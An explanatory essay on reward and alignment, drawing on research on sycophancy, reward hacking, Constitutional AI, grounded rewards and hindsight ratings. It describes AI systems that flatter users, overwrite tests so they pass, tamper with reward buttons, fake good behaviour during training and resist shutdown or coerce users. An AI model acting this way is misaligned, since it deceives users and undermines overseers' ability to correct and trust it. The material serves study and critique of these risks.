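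Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, so the reasoning might have seemed caring to a developer.

The main limitation is that the users were simulated. The researchers decided how these users would react, so the experiment shows what training does if some users react this way, but not how many real users do. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behaviour, but all the models tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

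### What flattery does to real people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about real users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do, using 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster behaved badly in all 2,000 posts, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The models also approved of 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

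Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and later accounts disagree about whether this is a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports it as a percentage. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reads it as percentage points, and the study's results support Lee. On the requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the *Science* article gives the models' average as 48% higher. A 48% increase would put the models at about 58%, while a 48-point increase would put them at 87%. Lee cites a newspaper's figure of 94% for the most flattering model, described as 55 points above people, which fits a gap in points. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was 0%, so a percentage increase would be undefined. The 49 is probably the average of 48,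 51 and 47, the figures for the three sets of prompts.

Cheng and colleagues calculated the 87% from only the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the user's action. A typical model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 requests.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make things better.

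After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the experiments with imagined disputes, the drops were 28% and 21%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

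Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence. Many described the flattering model as fair or objective. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants described the flattering and critical models this way about equally often.

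These experiments do not show how much of the difference came from flattery. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live experiment, the researchers told the critical model to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap may therefore come from eight rounds of criticism making people more apologetic and less fond of the critic. The study also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted or how many people actually apologised.

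Even so, training on ratings like these could teach a system to change people. The man who has quarrelled with his brother would reward the assistant that made him less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, but the GPT-4o episode suggests that training on users' approval can increase flattery in a real product. The influence may also accumulate. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot in which repeated exchanges with AI systems amplified people's biases.

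### Wanting whatever happens

One could reply that the man has lost nothing. He wanted a reconciliation he did not have, and he no longer wants one. If a good life is one in which a person's desires are fulfilled, the assistant has helped him.

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust to what is possible. The usual example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Adaptation is often healthy, as when an injured runner comes to love swimming. It is more troubling when a girl whose family will not let her study stops wanting to. The runner and the girl both end up with fewer frustrated desires, so counting frustrated desires does not distinguish the two cases.

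The philosophy paper *The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case of this. Nozick's experience machine gives people the illusion that the world matches their desires, whereas the desire machine performs minor brain surgery that makes them want everything that actually happens. They return to the real world delighted with all of it, including its injustices, and lose any motivation to change it.

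Their desires really are fulfilled, and they enjoy life more, so the operation seems worth doing under both desire theories and hedonism. Most people would find that conclusion hard to accept. The operation would also be easier for an AI system than reconciling the brothers, which requires the other brother's cooperation. Removing the man's wish to reconcile may take only conversation.

### Earlier desires against later ones

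We could explain what is wrong with the machine by judging a change in someone's desires by the desires they had before it, but *The Desire Machine* argues that this standard condemns almost every change. A girl who wants to be an astronaut is less likely to become one if she loses that desire, so by her present desires she should never lose it. By the same standard, most adults would have been wrong to abandon what they wanted as children.

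Judging by later desires avoids this problem but again favours the machine. If someone could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking, the second seems better because it is easier to fulfil. By the same reasoning, the best desires to acquire are those the world already fulfils, and these are the desires the machine provides.

A compromise is to allow changes that make a person's desires more coherent, for example by resolving conflicts between what she wants and what she wants to want. These changes would be gradual and start from her current desires, so she could refuse the machine. *The Desire Machine* objects that an adult's desires are not just a more coherent version of a five-year-old's. Terrible desires can also be coherent, such as Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia. Even if coherence explains why she should refuse the machine, it does not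 explain why her life would be worse after the operation.

The paper's solution is to give more weight to fulfilled desires for things worth wanting. This explains why the machine's customers are badly off, but it conflicts with the idea that a person's desires alone determine what is good for her. A developer who adopted it would need an account of what is worth wanting, and ratings alone could not provide one.

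### Changes a person would endorse on reflection

A more modest proposal leaves the judgment to the person whose wants change. The change would count as legitimate only if he would endorse it after thinking carefully, knowing its effects and how it came about. He may answer differently before and after the change, so it helps to ask at both points. The table lists plausible answers for the cases so far.

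| Change | Would the earlier self endorse it? | Would the later self endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob comes to love the piano | Yes, if he knew how much he would enjoy it | Yes |
| Derek becomes a poet | Yes | No |
| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes |
| Someone enters the desire machine | No | Yes |
| A girl who wanted to be an astronaut grows up to be a contented accountant | No | Yes |

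If a change needs only the later self's endorsement, the conspiracy theories and the desire machine are acceptable. If it needs only the earlier self's, they are ruled out, but so is growing up, and Derek becomes a miserable poet. If it needs both, only the piano is acceptable. No rule based on these endorsements can permit growing up and forbid the desire machine, because the later self endorses both and the earlier self endorses neither.

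A defender could say that the girl has not reflected properly and would approve of the accountant if she had an adult's knowledge and maturity. That is probably true, but a girl with an adult's maturity is already much like the later self whose authority is in question. Somebody also has to work out what she would think, which is the same problem as with informed preferences.

The system can also influence the reflection. A man who wonders whether his assistant has turned him against his brother may well ask the assistant. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often thought the flattering model was objective, so his sincere endorsement might be another effect of the flattery.

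Endorsement is more useful as a check on the methods a system uses. Cheng and colleagues suggested in an earlier version of their paper that people might stop liking flattery once they could recognise it. A developer could tell the man that his assistant supports nearly everyone who complains to it, and would probably have supported his brother too. If he then wants to apologise, his five stars were poor evidence of what he wants. If he doesn't, the change in him may still be bad. Bob, for example, might remain a conspiracy theorist even after learning exactly how he became one.

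Asking people beforehand also helps, but it does not always settle which of their wishes should prevail. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant could remind her of the earlier instruction and then order the food, letting her current wish prevail, or it could refuse, as she first asked. Either way, a rating from Alice that evening would reflect only one of her two conflicting wishes.

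## Reward as a teaching signal, and substitutes for human ratings

A driving instructor says "good" when a pupil checks her mirror and "careful" when she forgets. She can learn to drive well from these remarks, but they do not define good driving, and it would be odd if all she wanted was to hear "good". If AI systems learn from reward in the same way, they do not have to aim at it, so it may be a mistake to ask whether human reward is a coherent target.

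Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He does not expect reinforcement learning to produce such systems in general.

### What a reward does to a system

Turner gives the example of a system that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button. Each press strengthens whatever led the system to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The button played no part in those decisions, so the press does not strengthen a habit of seeking it. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant that the system must want. He proposes "cognition-updater" instead.

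A simple calculation shows the effect. Turner limits his argument to a family of training methods called policy gradients, which includes PPO, a common choice for RLHF. In the simplest version, the system has a score for each action and takes higher-scoring actions more often. On average, a round of training changes the score of action a by

$$\Delta_a = \eta\, p_a\,(R_a - \bar R)$$

Here p_a is how often the system currently takes the action, R_a is the reward for it, R̄ is the average reward over everything the system does, and η sets the step size.

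Suppose a robot puts an empty can in the bin half the time, for a reward of 1, and ignores it the other half, for a reward of 0. Once in a billion tries, it instead presses its own reward button and receives 1,000. With η = 1, the score for binning the can rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, while the score for pressing the button rises by about 0.000001. The robot will probably become a reliable cleaner long before it learns to press the button.

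Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning ends with the policy that earns the most reward, which here means pressing the button all day. Turner replies that their conditions do not hold in the real world, where no sensible learner tries everything. If they did hold for people, anyone would eventually travel across the world for cocaine if it was rewarding enough.

He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet few people make that their aim. Training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. A robot rewarded only for reaching a goal may learn to seek red objects if the goal is the only red object in the room. A robot that has learned to pursue tidiness has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

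People are an awkward exception to Turner's argument, because they do seem to care about reward to some extent. He concedes that most people would rather have the enjoyment of a pizza without the pizza than a pizza they could not enjoy, unless they were really hungry. He therefore expects capable systems to care somewhat about reward, but not mainly.

If Turner is right, human ratings can be useful without measuring value precisely. An evaluator might give the same candid advice four stars one day and five the next, but both ratings encourage candour as long as they are above average. Turner advises developers to ask how training can build good ways of thinking, instead of looking for an objective that is safe to maximise.

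But mistaken rewards also shape what a model learns. When Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved well-argued wrong answers, training strengthened whatever had produced those answers, whether or not the model was pursuing approval. Someone also has to decide which ways of thinking are good. An alignment target is therefore still needed to judge what a system has learned, even if the reward never has to represent that target.

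### Goals that fit the rewards

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, are more worried about what systems will learn to pursue. They agree that a system's goals can differ from its reward. In one experiment they describe, a system earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting keys was always useful. When the researchers provided more keys than boxes, the system went on collecting keys it could not use.

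Their rule of thumb is that, other things being equal, the more consistently a goal goes with reward, the more likely a system is to learn it. Suppose the cleaning robot puts 90 cans in the bin and pushes ten under a rug. Its owner sees only a clean floor and rewards it all 100 times. The goal "put cans in the bin" fits 90 of these rewards, while "make the floor look clean" and "get the owner to press the button" fit all 100.

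The first of these two rival goals comes from the owner's mistakes. Ngo and colleagues expect systems whose evaluators regularly hold false beliefs to learn to be convincing rather than truthful, since this earns more reward. The second goal, which concerns the feedback process itself, could arise even with a perfect evaluator, because interfering with the recorded reward scores well under any reward function. They also give a third route to bad goals, which is that many tasks require resources, so training may reinforce acquiring them for their own sake.

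Better supervision may not remove these goals. Ngo and colleagues expect future systems to be better at using what they know about their own training, including what their evaluators check. An early version of GPT-4 already correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its architecture and training. If the owner starts looking under the rug and marks the robot down, he may teach it to tidy properly or to hide cans somewhere else. A system with its own long-term goal could also behave well throughout training to keep that goal from being changed. Its high ratings would then reinforce a goal that no evaluator had noticed.

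Ngo and colleagues call their arguments pre-formal. They accept that a system may learn several goals at once, some of them good, but doubt that the good goals would always restrain the others. For example, a system that pursued both honesty and money might find schemes that satisfied its own version of honesty but that people would call dishonest.

Ngo and colleagues emphasise that training favours goals that always go with reward, while Turner emphasises that it favours habits the system already has when the reward arrives. Language models complicate Turner's argument because they learn from a great deal of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, before they receive any reward. He acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this when he wrote the essay, and that RLHF may well strengthen thoughts about reward.

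How often the robot tries the button could change what it learns. If the robot tries the button once in 100 attempts instead of once in a billion, and splits its other attempts equally between binning the can and ignoring it, the average reward is about 10.5. The score for pressing the button then rises by 0.01 × (1,000 − 10.5), or 9.9, while the score for binning falls by 4.7 because binning is now worse than average. Under the same training rule, the robot now learns to press its own button instead of cleaning.

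Byrnes expects something in between, that a system will tend to want the visible things that usually come just before its reward. A robot that earns reward whenever somebody presses a red button may therefore try to take control of the button without caring about the signal in the wire behind it, and this would be hardly any better for its owner than a robot that wanted the signal itself.

### What a model learns from cheating

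Coding models earn rewards when their programs pass tests. Sometimes a model can get the same reward by replacing the tests with a line of code that always reports success. Rewarding this exploit might teach the model only a trick for passing tests, or it might teach the model to cheat whenever it can get away with it.

Some evidence supports the more worrying possibility. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic researchers reported "natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL". Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in it, and emergent misalignment means that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways. Another paper it cites reports that even exploiting harmless tasks can have this effect.

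What a model learns also seems to depend on its instructions. Overwriting tests is cheating if the prompt tells the model to fix the program, but obedience if the prompt tells it to make the tests pass by any means. Research on "inoculation prompting" reports that telling models to misbehave during training can improve their behaviour afterwards. This supports Turner's claim that reward alone does not determine what a system learns, since a model can learn different things from the same act and the same reward.

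The improvement may be narrower than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* warns that common interventions can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it. For example, a model might behave well in ordinary tests but cheat again when a user's request resembles the training prompt. A critique from February 2026 argues that this kind of conditional learning confounds the results on inoculation prompting. Developers would therefore have to test a model both with and without the training prompt.

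### Written principles and AI judges

If human ratings train a model to behave in the wrong ways, developers can look for a different training signal. Suppose a woman training for a half-marathon asks a fitness assistant whether she should run on a sore knee. A human evaluator would have to judge the reply without knowing much about her knee. One alternative is to have an AI model judge the reply using written principles.

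Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, is the best-known version. As Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *RLHS*, a language model gives feedback on replies and refines them, generating data to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward model, much as in RLHF. For the fitness assistant, developers might write "encourage people to be active" and "do not put their health at risk". The model would use these principles to revise a draft about the knee, then compare pairs of replies and pick the one in each pair that follows them better.

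An AI judge can rate replies in place of a person. It does not get tired, and studies have found that training on AI feedback works about as well as training on human feedback. However, an AI judge can make the same mistake every time.

The principles also leave a lot for the judge to decide. Suppose it scores two replies from 0 to 10 on each principle.

| Reply | Encouragement | Safety |
|---|---|---|
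| "Keep going, you're doing brilliantly" | 9 | 2 |
| "Rest it for a week, then see a physiotherapist if it still hurts" | 4 | 8 |

If encouragement has a weight of w and safety has a weight of 1 − w, the first reply scores 2 + 7w and the second scores 8 − 4w. The judge picks the first whenever w is above 6/11, or about 55%. The developers never wrote down a weight, so it comes from the judge's training. They could add that safety always comes first, but someone would still have to decide whether a slight ache is a safety issue. Spizzirri makes a similar complaint about instructions to be helpful and harmless.

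Human ratings can influence this decision too, as they probably did when a model ranked answers by OpenAI's Model Spec. Evaluators who reward encouragement can therefore influence the judge meant to replace them. An automated grader, such as the one Anthropic used in training Claude Sonnet 5.5, also needs standards, which people must either choose or accept from a model.

The main advantage of written principles is that people can read them. A doctor could object to the principle "encourage people to be active" and propose an exception for injuries, whereas she would struggle to find the same fault in 100,000 ratings. But the company that wrote the principle still decides whether to change it.

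In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes doubts that written principles or AI judges will help much with the systems he expects to come after language models. He argues that developers write reinforcement learning's reward functions in code, not natural language, and that using other AI systems to help supervise these systems is unlikely to work. A developer could write a reward function that uses a language model's verdict, but training would then reward the system for finding replies that the language model overrates, just as it would with a human evaluator.

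### Rewards from measurable results

An assistant could also learn from what happens to the knee once someone follows the training plan. Richard Sutton, who formulated the reward hypothesis, and David Silver propose grounded rewards of this kind, which measure the effects of a system's actions, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Their examples include resting heart rate, exam results and the level of carbon dioxide in the air. They call ordinary ratings "human prejudgement" because people give them before seeing the effects, as when an expert approves a training plan that no one has followed yet. They think a system trained on such ratings cannot discover a plan whose merits its evaluators fail to appreciate.

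The idea fits Sutton's long-standing view that the biggest advances have come from machines that improve themselves using a lot of computing power and little built-in human knowledge (The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*). Mathematics is the most favourable case because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. If a valid proof is the aim, the reward comes very close to the target. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

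Fitness is harder to check, and checking it still involves people. Silver and Sutton count some human reports as grounded, such as whether someone liked a cake or how tired they feel after exercise. These differ from ordinary ratings because the person has eaten the cake, while an expert judging the recipe has to guess. The eater's report would still depend on how the question was worded, and the eater could still prefer an unhealthy cake.

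To steer such a system, Silver and Sutton suggest a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the system maximises some combination of measurements. At the upper level, the user says how satisfied she is, and her feedback adjusts the combination. They suggest that a neural network could combine the measurements, but a weighted sum is enough to show the idea:

$$R_w = \text{thousands of steps a day} + w \times \text{hours of sleep}$$

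Suppose the assistant can choose between three plans. The third, which is one of Byrnes's examples, is to attach the woman's step counter to a paint-shaking machine.

| Plan | Steps recorded a day | Hours of sleep | Reward with w = 1 | Reward with w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 15,000 | 6 | 21 | 39 |
| Moderate training | 9,000 | 8 | 17 | 41 |
| Step counter in a paint shaker | 100,000 | 8 | 108 | 132 |

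If the assistant knows only the first two plans, the scheme works well. It begins with w = 1 and recommends hard training. The woman reports that she is exhausted, the upper level raises w to 4, and moderate training becomes the better plan. One complaint corrects a mistake that would have affected every recommendation. Silver and Sutton think signs of human concern could similarly stop a paperclip-making system before it uses up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

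### The snake pit

The third plan illustrates Byrnes's objection. Raising w cannot make moderate training beat the paint shaker, because both plans give the woman eight hours of sleep and the shaker records more steps. The upper level could stop counting steps and reward only sleep, but the assistant could then earn more by drugging her. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines a scheme that combines 100 such measurements and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit". Choosing cleverly among the combinations does not help if all of them reward something dangerous.

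A defender can point out that the woman would notice her step counter was missing and complain. Her complaint could change the system's reward, even though the scheme, unlike an assistance game, does not require the system to be uncertain about what she wants. Byrnes answers that once her feedback is part of the reward, a capable system can get more reward by forcing her to approve, or by changing her until she does.

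He accepts that developers can fix such problems for now by training a system, seeing what it does, switching it off if they dislike the result, and changing the reward. He expects this approach to work for a while and to make a lot of money. It would fail once a system could plan well enough to treat being switched off as another obstacle. By then, the system might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

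Limiting the reward to short periods might help, because an assistant that cares only about the woman's fitness over the next hour gains little from seizing power. But it would have no reason to plan for a race in six months, and Silver and Sutton want systems that can pursue such long-term goals.

Byrnes is less worried about the language models of 2025, because they learned much of their behaviour from human writing. He thinks a model trained with RLHF to be kind draws on millions of examples of how people behave, whereas a system that learned nearly everything from reinforcement learning would lack these examples and would treat people well only when doing so served its goals. This fits Turner's picture of reward as a teaching signal, since the effect of reward depends on what the model has already learned.

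His argument is strong against any particular list of measurements, since each one he considers is easy to exploit. His claim that every possible combination is dangerous is weaker because he supports it with examples instead of a proof. The dangers also depend on what a system can do. An ordinary assistant might learn to shake a step counter, and its user could correct it. In another of his examples, the system forces her to exercise by threatening to kill her, which would work only if nobody could stop it.

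### Ratings given after the results are in

The woman herself could judge the advice once she knows what happened to her knee. Liang and colleagues tested this idea with shopping advice. They argue that an ordinary rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. If the user rates the chatbot after using the product, exaggerating no longer raises the rating.

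Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the method simulates them. A language model predicts what a user will decide and how the purchase will turn out. An evaluator sees the predicted outcome before rating the conversation. The prediction of whether the product is suitable does not use the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot cannot improve its rating by making the outcome look better than it is.

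In the main experiments, a user needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the details of three products, while the user had to ask. Liang and colleagues scored the result as

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

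A user who pays $1,500 for a suitable television when another costs $1,000 therefore gets 0.67.

The researchers used a larger language model in place of human evaluators and collected 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice. In one experiment, they trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on immediate ratings. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the users' true benefit was −0.71. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings had a satisfaction rating of 0.41 and a user benefit of 0.18. When the chatbot's own, smaller model simulated the outcomes, the simulations were less accurate, but the benefit was still 0.12.

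They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants chose what to ask, received replies written in advance by one of the chatbots, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted each return as regret.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
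|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a great deal. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback also did better on tests of truthfulness and privacy unrelated to shopping, though it was only slightly less sycophantic.

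Shopping for a required feature is an easy case for hindsight. The researchers assigned the requirement, so everyone knew what counted as success, and the user achieved it if the product had the feature. The woman with the sore knee is a harder case because she might recover despite bad advice or get worse despite good advice, and she would never see how the other plan would have turned out.

### Harms that arrive late or stay hidden

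Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight becomes more accurate as the evaluator sees further ahead. If she sees N steps of consequences, her comparison of two assistants can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Suppose each step is a month, each month's reward lies between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.95, so a lifetime's total cannot exceed 20. The error can then be as large as 19 with no hindsight (N = 0), 10.3 with 12 months of hindsight, and 0.9 with five years.

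Part of this improvement comes from the assumption that distant harms matter less. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100, and the error can still be as large as 54 after five years of hindsight. If running damages the woman's knee over 20 years, a rating after three months may be no better than one on the first day. The formula gives the worst case, but people discover most shopping mistakes sooner.

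Simulation could show 20 years of consequences in a few seconds, but only those the simulating model can predict. A model that cannot predict slow damage to knees would simulate a healthy runner every time. This error could not come from the assistant exaggerating, but training on it would still teach the assistant to give harmful advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated processes will need better simulations.

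Some harms never become visible to the rater. Delaying the rating does not help if a user never learns that her assistant sold her private data, or trusts an invented citation and never checks it. Byrnes has suggested a strict version of rating in hindsight, in which people press a reward button only when they are sure they will not regret it later. He thinks this could produce very profitable systems, because customers can usually tell whether a product works. But he expects it to work only until a system can seize the button, and he does not trust it for AI safety research, where people can believe a bad argument for years.

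The person may also have changed by the time she gives her rating. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking users for one judgement during a conversation and another after its consequences appear. It suggests that between the two, people sometimes reconstruct their preferences as well as correct their predictions. *Constructive Alignment* makes later endorsement one of its tests of a system, but notes that the verdict depends on when the person is asked. It uses her preferences at the time of evaluation, which resembles the final reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison.

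This choice works badly when the system caused the change. The man whose assistant turned him against his brother would give it five stars after a month and perhaps after ten years. Hindsight would not expose the assistant that made him stop wanting to apologise, though it would have exposed the one that lied about sending his apology, because his brother would eventually mention that no message had come.

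### Where the four questions go

The table shows what each approach does with the four questions about human reward.

| Approach | Is there a determinate target? | Can a number represent it? | Can human judgement reveal it? | Does it survive strong optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as a teaching signal | Moved to whoever decides what a system should learn | Answered in part: a reward can teach without measuring value | Left open: shared mistakes still teach bad habits | Left open: it depends on which goals the system learns |
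| Written principles with AI feedback | Moved to the authors of the principles | Moved to the AI judge, which weighs principles that conflict | Moved to the authors and to the data that trained the judge | Left open: a system can exploit the judge's errors |
| Rewards from measurable results | Answered for tasks such as formal proofs; otherwise moved to whoever picks the measurements | Moved to the choice of weights | Answered in part: nobody has to predict the results | Left open wherever a system can tamper with the measurements or the user |
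| Ratings given in hindsight | Left open: earlier and later judgements can conflict | Left open | Answered in part: people can correct mistakes that come to light in time | Answered in part: false promises stop paying, but hidden harm and changing the user may still pay |
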